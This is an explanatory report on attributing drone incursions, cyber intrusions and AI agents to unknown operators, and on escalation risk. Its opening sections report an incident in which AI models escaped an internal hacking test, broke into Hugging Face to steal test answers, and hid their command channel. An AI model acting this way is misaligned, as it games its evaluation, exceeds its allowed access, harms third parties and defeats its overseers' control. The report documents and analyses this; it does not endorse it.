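# Escalation Risk from Drones, Cyber Operations and AI Agents Whose Operator Is Unknown

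## What it means for an operator to be unknown

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its internal systems. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave a fairly full account of what the agent had done, but the company did not know which model the agent ran on and named nobody as responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in, having escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability.

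Between those two dates, Hugging Face faced a problem that governments also face with drones and cyber operations. An autonomous system had done harm, and its operator was unknown. An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a human steering each step. Its operator is the person or group that launched it and set its task. Some operators act for a sponsor, which is a state or another organisation. If an intelligence service pays a smuggler to fly a drone over a port, the smuggler is the operator and the service is the sponsor.

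A victim that doesn't know who attacked it can blame someone, strike back, harden its defences or wait, but the choice depends heavily on who the attacker was. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, an American research organisation, ran four times with current and former officials and policy analysts, who played the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who had launched it. If China had done it, the players reasoned, it was an act of war, and the United States should move to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI agent outside anyone's control had done it, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They judged these responses mutually exclusive.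 Without knowing the attacker, they could recommend only defensive measures, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Four scripted two-hour sessions prove little about what a real cabinet would do, but a real cabinet would face the same conflict between options, because it is very hard to mobilise against China while pooling network defences with it.

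### Detection and attribution

Someone has to detect a drone before anyone can attribute it to an operator, and either step can fail without the other. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin fired for hours at North Vietnamese attackers who were not there. North Vietnamese boats had attacked one of the ships two days earlier, so the culprit seemed obvious. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study of escalation for the US Air Force, recounts that American aircraft then struck North Vietnamese naval facilities and Congress passed a resolution authorising the president to use force. Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because it had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know who was behind them.

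With small drones, detection is often the weaker of the two. *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), a report from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), discusses an investigation by two Dutch news outlets, Trouw and Dronewatch. They reviewed 61 sightings from autumn 2025 in 11 European countries and found no confirmation of a hostile or illegal drone in 55 of them. When Denmark's Defence Command reviewed its own incidents in June 2026, it had no validated baseline of normal drone activity to compare them with. Deep Cuts' *A Three Body Problem*, a brief on air incursions over NATO territory, describes how observers then mistake routine military friction for deliberate signalling, signalling for escalation, and civilian drones for the work of a foreign state.

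### The three questions of attribution

Once something was certainly there, attribution consists of three findings:

1. What was the system?
2. Who operated it?
3. Who ordered or sponsored the act, if anyone did?

Edwards and colleagues ask whether the hardware of the drones over Europe is Russian or follows a known Russian pattern, and who launched the drones, from where, and under whose immediate direction. They also ask whether the Kremlin is running a campaign at all, or whether researchers are grouping together separate activities by Russian intelligence services, some other foreign actor and petty criminals hired over Telegram.

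The same three questions apply to malware and AI agents with little adjustment. For malware, the first is about the code and tools, the second is about the people who controlled it, and the third is about the government or gang that gave them the job. For an AI agent, the first is about the model and the software that lets it act, the second is about whoever started it, and the third is about whether anyone asked for what it did.

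Identifying a drone or an AI model rarely identifies its operator. Anyone who buys or captures a Russian drone can fly it, and Russia can fly drones bought in a shop. Edwards and colleagues consider the use of commercial or modified aircraft to preserve deniability a credible hypothesis. Identifying an AI model usually reveals even less about its operator, because a popular model has many users and anyone can download an open-weight one. In the Hugging Face intrusion, however, one of the two models was a research prototype that existed only inside OpenAI, so identifying that model would also have identified the operator.

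The third question can also have the answer "nobody". An unordered act is a harmful act by an autonomous system that no human instructed or intended. It still has an operator. OpenAI launched its models and set them a task, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, and the models broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. In its technical report of August 2026 OpenAI called their actions "unintended". That is a convenient word for any operator, and a state that had ordered an attack would have every reason to use it too, so the claim that nobody gave an order needs evidence just as much as the claim that somebody did. (Whether a state answers in law for an act it did not order is a further matter, with rules of its own.)

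### What autonomy removes

Autonomy removes evidence that could help investigators identify the operator in older incidents. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, it could produce the pilot, which disproved Washington's claim that a weather flight had strayed off course. A drone has no pilot aboard, but if a person steers it by radio, a well-placed receiver can help locate the other end of the radio link. A drone that follows a programmed route needs no such link. A drone that uses the mobile phone network falls between these cases. Drones recovered in Poland reportedly carried Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards, which lead an investigator first to a local phone company.

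AI agents can make the operator behind a network intrusion similarly hard to identify. Human intruders can reveal themselves through their working hours, native language and habits, and they have to keep reconnecting to give commands, whereas an agent can plan its next step itself. The agent at Hugging Face did keep a channel for instructions, but it moved that channel among public internet services, so tracing it leads to a bystander.

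Of these, the absence of an order is the least familiar. To attribute an act, intelligence analysts often look for evidence that someone ordered it, such as an intercepted call or a payment, or reason backwards from who stood to gain. If nobody ordered the act, there is no order to intercept, and reasoning from motive can implicate an innocent rival. An investigator who asked which enemy of Hugging Face would want its data would not have guessed that the target was a set of exam answers.

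Investigators who recover the program may also be unable to tell what its user wanted. An essay by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, says that older autonomous systems followed known rules and were fairly predictable, whereas agents built on large language models can respond differently to the same input and may choose steps that depart from the user's intention. If so, an investigator who recovers an agent and its instructions may run it again and see it do something else.

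All this concerns evidence at the scene, but the operator may still hold plenty of evidence. OpenAI had noticed the anomalous activity on its own side, and its announcement publicly settled the matter.

### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in a conflict's intensity or scope that at least one side considers significant. According to a RAND study, the thresholds exist in the minds of the parties, so one side can cross a threshold without knowing it exists. The study distinguishes three ways escalation happens.

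Escalation is deliberate when a party knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain from it. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War hoping to cripple the British war economy. Escalation is inadvertent when a party acts on purpose but does not foresee how the other side will take it. In late 1950, UN forces pushed into North Korea after their planners had considered and dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention. China sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the event that set it off. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

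Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. A threat may deter deliberate escalation, but it does not help when an adversary crosses a line it cannot see or makes a navigation error. The first problem calls for explaining where the line is, and the second for better equipment, training and orders. The remedies can also conflict, since measures meant to deter an enemy may make accidents more likely. A victim that does not know the operator cannot tell which remedy it needs. An act that an AI agent takes without orders is accidental from the operator's side, but looks to the victim like a patient and purposeful attack. If the victim then misattributes the attack and retaliates against the wrong party, its response is intentional but rests on a false belief. RAND places such responses close to accidental escalation.

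This danger may be smaller than it sounds. MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents* argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that history offers few examples of wars that broke out without policymakers' authorisation. The RAND examples are consistent with this. Chinese leaders decided to enter Korea, and German leaders decided to bomb London in earnest. Both governments made these decisions after a mistake, so it is worth asking what each believed at the time, and on what evidence.

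### The armed attack threshold and NATO's Articles 4 and 5

Under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, a state may use force in self-defence against an "armed attack". The level of force at which an act counts as one is called the armed attack threshold. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, under which NATO members come to each other's aid, depends on the same threshold. Wiedemar's *NATO Article 5 collective defense in cyberspace* explains that the alliance decides case by case whether a cyberattack has crossed it. According to NATO, an armed attack need not be an overt strike by a state. For example, the allies invoked Article 5 after Al Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. Associated Press' *Explaining NATO’s Article 4 after Estonia sought consultations over Russian airspace violation* (2025) points out that this is the only time Article 5 has been invoked, and that each member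 chooses what help to give.

Article 4 requires much less than Article 5. Any NATO member may bring a security concern to the other allies for discussion, even if it has not determined who was behind an incident. By NATO's count in July 2026, members had invoked Article 4 nine times since 1949. The allies do not have to invoke it before Article 5, and they did not do so in 2001.

A single drone over an airport falls far below the threshold for an armed attack, but many small acts together might reach it. A NATO official told Reuters that the cumulative impact of significant malicious cyber activities might in certain circumstances count as an armed attack, but would not say how serious it would have to be (Pearson and Landay, 2022). Adding incidents up in this way assumes that the same actor is behind them. Twenty intrusions by twenty unconnected operators are a policing problem, so the answer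 to the third question of attribution can determine whether the incidents can be counted together.

### How evidence changes a probability

Attribution seldom ends in proof, and it helps to have a way of saying how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion. Bayes' rule does this most simply in odds. Start with the prior odds that a suspect is guilty, before the new evidence. Multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the suspect is guilty than if not. The result is the posterior odds:

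prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Suppose that a drone has closed a coastal airport and that investigators give a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that state A sent it. They then learn that a tanker linked to A was within range. The figures are invented:

- If such a tanker is there 60% of the time when A is guilty and 10% when it is not, the ratio is 6: 1/4 × 6 = 6/4, a probability of 60%.
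- If A's tankers pass so often that the second figure is 50%, the ratio is 1.2: 1/4 × 1.2 = 1.2/4, a probability of about 23%.

The tanker is the same in both lines, but they differ in how often it would have been there anyway. News reports tend to leave that figure out.

A ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly bears on the question, even if it looks striking. Edwards and colleagues use this reasoning, without the arithmetic, against the Dutch finding about the 55 unconfirmed sightings. They argue that European detectors were so poor that most sightings would have gone unconfirmed whether or not the drones were real. This is a fair reply, but they also call a high rate of false reports "analytically consistent with Russian operational design". The same reasoning weakens that claim, because false reports are just as consistent with a nervous public mistaking aeroplanes for drones.

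Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces of evidence are independent of one another, given guilt or innocence. Ten newspaper reports that repeat one witness count as one piece of evidence. A false flag, evidence planted to make an act look like someone else's, lowers the ratio towards 1 or below it, because a planted clue turns up even when the suspect is innocent. Each of the three questions also needs its own odds. A serial number, for example, may be nearly conclusive about who built a drone but almost worthless for identifying who sent it.

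### Knowing and naming

Public attribution is a political decision to name the responsible party, and a government can be confident who that is without naming it. By July 2026 no European government had publicly attributed any of the drone sightings in the IISS study to Russia, although, according to Edwards and colleagues, numerous governments informally believed that Russia was behind some of them. Germany's interior minister blamed a state actor but did not formally identify Russia. Edwards told reporters that every government the researchers spoke to would welcome publication of their report, which The Aviationist's *New Report Blames Russia’s Shadow Fleet for Europe Drone Incursions* (2026) relays as a sign of tacit approval. It may be, but publication also lets a government have an accusation aired without making it or showing its evidence. The public learns of these private beliefs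 through off-the-record interviews, which the IISS study itself describes as "inherently non-falsifiable".

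## How a drone is traced to whoever launched it

Investigators trace a drone by working backwards from where it was sighted. They first need sensor records confirming that a drone was there, then a radio signal, wreckage or a flight path that leads towards a launch point, and finally evidence linking a person or ship to that point. Investigations of most European sightings from 2024 to 2026 got no further than the first step. Much of the dispute over Russia's role in them is about what can be concluded from such limited evidence.

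### Why sensors miss small, low drones

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echo. The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a drone that reflects a ten-thousandth as much as an airliner is detectable at only a tenth of the distance. The Earth's curve also hides low drones. For an antenna 20 metres up and a drone at 50 metres, the radar horizon is about 48 km away, and hills and buildings bring it closer. Trees, waves and road traffic return echoes too. Engineers usually remove these by filtering out anything that moves slowly, which can also remove a slow drone. Edwards and colleagues note that Europe built its radars for fast, high aircraft, and that civil air traffic control depends on aircraft signalling their presence.

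Radio receivers can pick up the signals between a drone and its pilot, if there are any. Microphones can recognise the whine of small motors over a few hundred metres, but their range is shorter in wind and they work poorly in noisy places such as airports. Cameras and thermal imagers are good at telling a drone from a bird if they are pointed at it and have a clear view. Eyewitnesses at night are the least reliable, because a light in a dark sky gives little clue to its size or distance, and an airliner flying straight towards the observer seems to hover.

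These sensors fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is strong evidence. A radar track, a radio signal and a thermal image of the same object at the same moment are nearly independent of one another.

### Following the control link

A direction finder measures the bearing of a radio transmitter, and bearings taken from two different places cross at the transmitter's position. An error of two degrees shifts that position by about 700 metres at 20 km and by about 7 km at 200 km. A police patrol can work with an error of 700 metres, but an error of 7 km in the waters around Denmark might take in several ships. Receivers also pick up the drone's video signal more easily than the pilot's commands, because the drone is higher up, and tracing the video signal locates only the drone.

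Operators can prevent direction finders from locating them by programming the drone's route in advance, but they also have other methods. A drone controlled over the mobile network looks like another phone, and its pilot can be in another country. *Russia's Shadow Fleet May Be Launching Drones From Tankers*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Russia has long practised controlling drones over mobile networks and over mesh networks, in which each device passes signals on to the next. An IISS (2026) dossier on military drones describes how both sides in Ukraine also put relays on other drones. A direction finder may therefore locate a relay instead of the pilot. Some drones are controlled through a fibre-optic cable that they unreel in flight, so they emit no radio control signal. The cable limits their range to tens of kilometres, and it may still be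 on the ground the next morning, leading back to the launch site.

The radio horizon also matters for the theory that ships launched the drones over Europe. Edwards and colleagues argue that the flat terrain of the Netherlands and northern Germany would let signals pass unimpeded from a ship in the North Sea to a drone several hundred kilometres inland. But the curve of the Earth would still block direct signals to a low-flying drone at that distance. If the ship's antenna is 20 metres above the water, a drone 200 km away has to fly at about 1,900 metres to stay in direct contact, and a drone 300 km away at about 4,700 metres, where radar can detect it far more easily. The operator could avoid this limit with a relay, a mobile connection or a programmed route, but each would also make the ship harder to find by radio.

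Failed jamming is ambiguous for similar reasons. When jamming did not stop the drones reported over the Belgian air base at Kleine-Brogel in November 2025, the defence minister, Theo Francken, concluded that skilled operators had tested the base's frequencies and adapted. He may have been right, but jamming a control link also has no effect on a drone that isn't using one, or on a distant aeroplane mistaken for a drone.

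### What wreckage can show

Investigators can learn things from a crashed drone that no sensor can detect. The serial number identifies the manufacturer, which may know the first buyer. The flight log may show where the drone took off and the route it flew, unless the operator wiped or encrypted it. Investigators can trace a SIM card to an account and to the phone company's record of where and when the card connected, but they may get no further if the buyer paid cash or gave a false name.

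A drone's individual parts are weaker evidence of who made it than its overall design and software. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is committed to advancing drone technology* reports that Russian drone production still depends on Western components, some of which arrive through intermediaries in China. A Western chip in the wreckage therefore doesn't rule out Russia.

Tracing a drone depends heavily on wreckage. Trouw and Dronewatch reviewed 61 sightings and found only four cases of confirmed Russian drones, in Poland, Romania and Moldova, according to The Moscow Times' *Majority of Reported Drone Incidents in Europe Not Linked to Russia* (2025). NATO aircraft had shot the drones down or investigators had identified them from debris. Farther west, investigators had no comparable wreckage to examine. Guards at Volkel, a Dutch air base, fired at as many as ten reported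 drones on 21 November 2025, and nobody recovered any wreckage. Edwards and colleagues add that a ship's crew could deliberately ditch a drone in the sea after its flight.

### Working back from range and heading

Without a radio link or a wreck, investigators have to estimate the launch area from the drone's range. A drone that can fly 200 km to its target took off somewhere within a circle of about 126,000 square kilometres, almost three times the area of Denmark. The Orlan-10, a petrol-engined Russian reconnaissance drone that Edwards and colleagues consider a candidate, has an advertised range of 500 km. A circle of that radius around Copenhagen includes Berlin and Oslo.

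A drone's heading narrows the area it could have been launched from only if it flew straight, and a pilot who wants to conceal the launch point has good reason not to fly straight. On 3 January 2025, up to 20 large drones flew over the Danish port of Køge and disappeared over the bay at high speed. Police officers on the scene confirmed the sighting, which Edwards and colleagues count among their clearest uncontested cases. It is strong evidence that drones were there but much weaker evidence of where they came from, since a drone heading out over a bay may be returning to a ship, to a beach farther along the coast, or to somewhere inland by a roundabout route.

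The same doubt applies to Volkel, which lies deep inland. Edwards and colleagues argue that drones from the sea would have had to pass closer and easier targets to reach it, which would show how determined their operators were. But the operators could equally have launched them nearby. *Drones on NATO's Northern Flank*, a think-tank brief from BISI, reports that Denmark's defence minister considered a local launch likely in the Danish case, either from land or from a vessel.

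### The IISS study

Edwards and colleagues tried to learn more about who launched the drones by looking at ships. They collected 144 reported drone incidents in 13 countries between August 2024 and February 2026, leaving out those assessed as hobby flights or spillover from the war in Ukraine. About 48% were over military facilities, 26% over critical infrastructure and 18% over civilian airports. Reports averaged four a month until August 2025, then rose to 22.5 a month from September to December.

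The study draws on news reports, interviews with European defence and intelligence officials, conflict incident data from the organisation ACLED, and ship tracking data from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which ships use to broadcast their identity, position and course. For selected incidents, the researchers mapped nearby ships, mostly from the shadow fleet of tankers that carry sanctioned oil, chiefly Russian, under opaque ownership and changing flags. Because crews can switch AIS off or broadcast a false position, the researchers also used satellite radar, which can detect ships that are not broadcasting.

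The analysts assess it as "highly likely" that the Kremlin conducted a drone campaign over Europe, and "likely" that Russian-linked ships were used to launch or recover the drones. They have only medium confidence that the Kremlin itself led the campaign, and cannot tell from open sources whether it directed the campaign centrally or rival Russian agencies were each pursuing their own aims. These ratings are compatible because analysts use "highly likely" to describe how probable something is and "medium confidence" to describe how good the evidence is. A reader who sees only "highly likely" will still be too sure of the conclusion.

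Other coverage has blurred these distinctions. Small Wars Journal's *The Shadow Fleet's Sky War* (2026) describes all 144 incidents as tied to Russian shadow vessels, whereas Edwards and colleagues attribute only an unspecified subset to ships. ACLED's own count, cited in The i Paper's *Putin is flying spy drones over critical UK sites* (2026), was 56 drones potentially launched from the shadow fleet in 18 months.

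Edwards and colleagues think coordination explains the convergence of their four sources better than coincidence does. Their argument would be stronger if the sources were independent. ACLED's record depends on what people report, as the researchers acknowledge, so it overlaps with the news coverage, which officials also read. A false sighting at an airport can therefore appear in three of the four sources, and only ship tracking is clearly independent.

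The concentration of reports around military sites also has an innocent explanation. Guards watch the sky over air bases all night, while few people watch it over farmland. Even if observers were equally likely to mistake something for a drone anywhere, reports would still cluster around bases.

### How much a nearby ship proves

The ship maps don't show the share of ordinary nights on which a suspect ship is within range. That share limits how strongly finding a suspect ship within range supports the claim that one launched a given drone. Even if a guilty ship were certain to be within range, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 1 divided by that share.

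If, for example, a suspect ship is within 200 km of a coastal site on 80% of all nights, finding one near a sighting has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.25. An investigator who initially put the probability that the drone came from such a ship at 20% should raise it to no more than 24%. If a suspect ship is there on only 10% of nights, the ratio could be as high as 10, which would raise the probability to 71%.

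The number of ships under suspicion has a large effect on this. Assume, again purely for illustration, that each ship is within 200 km of the site on 1% of nights and that the ships move independently:

| Ships on the suspect list | Nights with at least one in range | Highest likelihood ratio | Highest probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 72% |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5 | 39% |
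| 160 | 80% | 1.25 | 24% |

A list of ships drawn up before the sightings could therefore be informative if it is short, but a long one is nearly useless. Estimates of the shadow fleet's size run from about 600 to 1,600 vessels, according to SWP (2026), a German research institute, and many of the Russian oil cargoes from the Baltic pass Denmark. ACLED regards the fleet as a platform for drone flights, but it too warned that attribution is difficult because so many of these ships are near incidents (quoted in The Independent's *Russia is firing warning shots off the Isle of Wight*, 2026).

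The list of ships in the IISS study also changes from case to case, and each addition raises the chance of a match on a night when no ship launched anything. When an Irish naval crew saw four large drones off Dublin in December 2025, the ships of interest were a Maltese-flagged, Bulgarian-owned vessel about 60 km away and an unidentified one that appeared on satellite radar but not on AIS. For the French submarine base at Île Longue, the study mentions ships 350 and 370 km away. Two of the tankers on the Copenhagen maps were docked in Denmark at the time. For the Volkel incident, the study names the Cgas Leopard among the ships loitering off the Dutch and French coasts, although a note to its map says that no AIS data exist for that ship for the period.

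Gaps in AIS data are similarly hard to interpret. Switching off a transponder just before a drone appears is suspicious, but shadow-fleet crews also do this to hide oil transfers, and electronic interference can make an innocent ship seem to vanish or jump. UNITED24 Media's *German Bases Targeted* reports that the cargo ship Hav Dolphin disappeared from AIS and reappeared 26 nautical miles away on a day when others in the area recorded GPS disruption. Investigators will nearly always find a suspect if they treat broadcasting a position and not broadcasting one as equally incriminating.

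None of this rules out the ships. The tanker Arctica was in the wider area for Køge, Copenhagen, Volkel and Île Longue, and a ship that was repeatedly near sightings would deserve attention if it were rarely near those places otherwise. Researchers could check this by taking several hundred nights without a reported drone and counting how often the same ship list and radius produced a match. Edwards and colleagues report no such comparison, and without one the maps mainly show that the drones could have been launched from the ships.

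### Dronewatch's objections

In an earlier review with Trouw, Dronewatch found that many reported drones were aircraft, helicopters, stars or planets. In its reply to the IISS, which The Aviationist quotes, Dronewatch says that no one has observed a launch, intercepted a command link or released forensic data tying a drone to a Russian ship. The Aviationist points out that a research institute could hardly have obtained such material, and that governments that have it may withhold it to protect their intelligence sources.

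Dronewatch raises other objections, according to The Insider's *IISS report linking Russia's "shadow fleet" to drones in Europe*. It says that investigators traced one flyover at the British air base of Lakenheath in November 2024 to an American F-15 fighter, and one Belgian case to a police helicopter. It also doubts that the Orlan-10 was involved, because the drone's engine should show up on thermal cameras and it does not fly with the flashing lights that many witnesses saw. Dronewatch also reports that inspections of shadow-fleet ships found no equipment for launching or recovering drones.

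The inspections seem to me the most telling of these points only if the inspectors arrived promptly, which is often unclear.

Finding no drone aboard a ship doesn't rule it out as the launch site, because the crew has time to throw the drone overboard before anyone boards. Similarly, the mistaking of an F-15 for a drone at Lakenheath lowers confidence in the other sightings but doesn't explain them all. A public appeal about the British bases produced about 170 reports, and Edwards and colleagues say around half seemed credible because several witnesses agreed or images matched no known air traffic.

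Investigators sometimes identify the pilot. They identified one around the naval arsenal at Wilhelmshaven, Germany, a 69-year-old German, and found no evidence of state involvement, according to UAS Vision's *How Seven German Students Unmasked Russia's 'Drone Motherships'*.

### What the Danish military and police found

Denmark examined its reported drone sightings more publicly than most countries, and its institutions reached different conclusions. In June 2026 the Defence Command published an evaluation of the two weeks from 22 September to 6 October 2025, when military units made about 200 special reports of objects in the air. B.T.'s *Forsvaret konkluderer at der var droner i Danmark* (2026) reports that the evaluation relied on technical information and soldiers' reports, and concluded that drones had been present in several cases. The evaluation did not examine where the drones came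 from, and neither the defence minister nor the chief of defence would say whether he knew.

The police were less sure that there had been any drones. B.T.'s *Medie* (2026) cites a survey of Denmark's 12 police districts by the broadcaster TV 2. Eight had finished their inquiries, and none could establish with certainty that illegal drones had flown. South-east Jutland's police checked radar and telecom data, surveillance video and witness statements, but could neither confirm nor rule out illegal flights. *Endnu en politikreds melder om manglende dronebeviser* (Poulsen, 2026) reports that Copenhagen's police reached the same result about the airport after nine months.

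In central and western Jutland, more than 900 members of the public contacted the police between 25 September and 3 October. B.T.'s *Midt- og Vestjyllands Politi har ikke fundet beviser for droner* (2026) quotes a chief inspector as saying that a large share had very probably seen helicopters, aeroplanes or satellites. Detectives investigated some of the other reports more closely. The technical evidence did not support the witnesses' accounts, but detectives could not rule out illegal drones.

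The military and police findings are compatible. Soldiers had some technical data of their own, while the police dealt largely with calls from a worried public. Copenhagen's police were also asking a narrower question, whether anyone could face criminal liability, as B.T.'s *Københavns Politi præsenterer konklusioner af droneefterforskning* (2026) explains. Answering that takes more than evidence that a drone was probably there. The police findings don't rule out drones, and the Defence Command's findings don't establish that Russia was responsible.

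Trained observers could also be uncertain. At the Borris firing range, soldiers fired small arms after seeing something in the air. The June evaluation concluded that they had not fired at a manned aircraft, but on 1 October 2026 the armed forces called a press conference to present a new account of the shooting, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Forsvarsministeren udtaler sig om dronehændelsen* (2026).

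### Can poor detection explain the missing proof?

For a single sighting, the reply by Edwards and colleagues to the Dutch review is right that a lack of confirmation proves little where detection is poor. Suppose a real drone had only a 10% chance of leaving anything that would confirm it. An unconfirmed sighting would then be 90% likely if the drone was real and close to certain if it was not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.9, so the lack of confirmation should hardly change anyone's view of whether the drone was real.

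If each drone's chance of being confirmed is independent of the others, 20 real drones would all escape confirmation about 12% of the time, and 40 would do so less than 2% of the time. Independence is doubtful here, because sites with no detectors would all fail to confirm drones. Still, the reply is much more convincing if a few real drones were mixed in with many mistaken sightings than if there was a large campaign.

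It rules out only one test, so it does not by itself make the hypothesis untestable. The claim by Edwards and colleagues that false reports also fit a Russian design is a bigger problem, because if confirmed drones and false alarms fit the hypothesis equally well, neither is evidence for it. The hypothesis could also explain the flashing lights either way, since a drone flying dark would be hiding and a drone with its lights on would be provoking a response for its operators to study.

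The ship theory can be tested. If Russian-linked ships launched many of the drones, sites that install better sensors should start to record tracks leading out to sea. Sightings should be more common when suspect ships are in range, and prompt searches should sometimes find control stations, catapults or recovery nets. The few results so far are mostly unfavourable. UNITED24 Media reports that Dutch, German and Belgian authorities searched the Hav Dolphin and the Lauga for drones in May 2025 and found no evidence. The theory may still be true, but calling it "likely" overstates the evidence because it has passed few tests.

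### The drone near the Charles de Gaulle

In February 2026 Swedish forces jammed a drone about 12 km from where the French aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle was anchored during a visit to Malmö. By the next day the Swedish military had assessed that the drone was probably Russian and had come from the Zhigulevsk, a Russian signals intelligence ship that had entered Swedish territorial waters. Edwards and colleagues treat this as a public attribution in their conclusion, though they say elsewhere that no government had made one. Burrows (2026), in *Russia waged a drone campaign in Europe*, likewise names Sweden as the only country to have blamed Moscow directly.

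Sweden had several advantages. Its forces were guarding a visiting French carrier and were ready for drones, so they did not have to reconstruct the event later from phone calls. The drone was close to the Russian ship, so there were few other places it could have been launched from. It also responded to jamming, which suggests that it was using radio signals for control or navigation. Tankers pass southern Sweden constantly, but a Russian intelligence ship is seldom inside Swedish waters beside a French carrier, so its presence was far stronger evidence than a tanker's would have been.

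In an earlier case, in November 2024, a team protecting the British carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth in Hamburg spotted a drone 1.5 metres across and tried to jam it. The drone flew off towards a container terminal, and nobody has publicly tied it to an operator. Like the Swedes, the defenders saw the drone, but they had no identifiable ship or pilot to connect it to.

Edwards and colleagues are right that the Malmö incident proves drones can practicably be launched from ships. It makes their wider theory only somewhat more plausible, because an intelligence ship carries trained crew and equipment that a tanker would have to take aboard. Sweden could also skip the last step of attribution, because the Zhigulevsk is a Russian spy ship and belongs to the Russian state. If the drone had come from a tanker flagged in Sierra Leone and managed from Dubai, investigators would still have had to find out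 who put it on board.

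## How a cyber operation is traced and when governments name its author

Investigators can look for a drone's operator within the drone's range of the victim, but hackers can attack from any distance. Still, a network intrusion usually leaves more evidence than a drone flight, because the intruders have to send commands through some computer, run their code on the victim's machines, and steal or break something. Investigators can compare these traces with those from earlier intrusions.

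Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, divide attribution into three levels. Technicians establish how the intruders got in, analysts work out what kind of operation it was, and senior officials judge who was responsible and why. Certainty usually falls with each level, since investigators can learn from a log file how someone entered a network but rarely why. They therefore often know that one team carried out several intrusions long before they know whom the team works for. They give the team a nickname, such as Turla or Lazarus, and may not connect it to a government until years later, if at all.

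### Servers and addresses

Intruders need servers to control their malware and collect stolen files. If they rent a server, the hosting company has registration records. If they use their own, investigators may be able to trace it to their premises. If they hijack one, the trail leads to its innocent owner. Groups often reuse servers to save time and money, so finding the same server in two intrusions is good evidence that one team was behind both.

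Intruders also have to connect to these servers themselves, normally through Tor or a similar service that conceals their internet address. One lapse can be enough to identify them. Rid and Buchanan describe how Hector Monsegur, a leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, once forgot to use Tor before logging in to a chat system that the FBI had penetrated.

An internet address identifies only the last computer an intruder's connection passed through, and the intruder can choose that computer. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade (2016), in *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks*, give the example of Cloud Atlas, a group whose connections came mainly from South Korea. Most of the addresses belonged to home routers that the group had hacked.

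Registration records are more useful when they lead to a person. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used such records to trace the nickname "cpyy" to a man called Chen Ping, and then found his online photo album. Pictures in a folder named "office" matched the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit. Forging such a trail would take a lot of patience, because it has to look like a real person's everyday life.

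### Code and tools

Programmers reuse their own code, so matching code in two programs can be evidence of a common author. The evidence is stronger when the code is rare, and very weak when the match is in a hacking tool that anyone can download. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, shared important parts with a spying program called Duqu. There is strong evidence of a common author because Duqu's makers had Stuxnet's source code, the version that programmers write, and not just the finished program that anyone with an infected machine could copy.

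A program may also contain traces of the computer it was written on, such as language settings, folder names and the time when its source code was turned into a working program. These traces are easy to fake. Different versions of Cloud Atlas's malware contained Arabic text, Hindi characters and the phrase "God_Save_The_Queen". When researchers ran samples to see what the group would send next, some received an unrelated program that looked Chinese. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade, who then worked for the Russian security firm Kaspersky, believe the hackers had recognised the researchers' machines and were trying to confuse them.

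Even genuine evidence in the code mainly points to who wrote the tool. Hackers can share, sell, leak or steal tools, so someone else may have used it on the victim's network.

### Working hours and targets

Hackers who work for a government tend to keep office hours. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. According to the indictment, they had set their systems to check for instructions during the Shanghai working day and switched them off at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Rid and Buchanan consider such patterns easy to fake. The compilation time stored in a file certainly is, but it is harder to keep a whole team typing commands at three in the morning for months. The hours also identify only a time zone, which Shanghai shares with Singapore and Perth.

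A spy's choice of targets is hard to disguise, because the spy has to go after what the sponsor wants. One espionage program revealed in 2014 searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". Those search terms rule out most criminals, but many governments would like to read such files. A saboteur who wants to frame another country has more freedom, because the damage doesn't have to be useful to anyone. The saboteur can pick whatever targets that country would be expected to attack.

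The identity of the target can also bias investigators. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators discovering that local Shia activists were responsible for the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. The investigators might then assume, even without evidence, that Iran had ordered it.

### Intelligence from inside the attacker's systems

Governments can use sources that companies mostly lack, including intercepted calls, informants and their own intrusions into the hackers' computers. One of the first big cases, known as Moonlight Maze, was a series of thefts from American military and research networks that came to light in 1998. The FBI was initially overwhelmed. The Defense Department then brought in intercepts, informants and old overhead photographs of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. This evidence, rather than the traces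 in the victims' networks, allowed investigators to attribute the thefts to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

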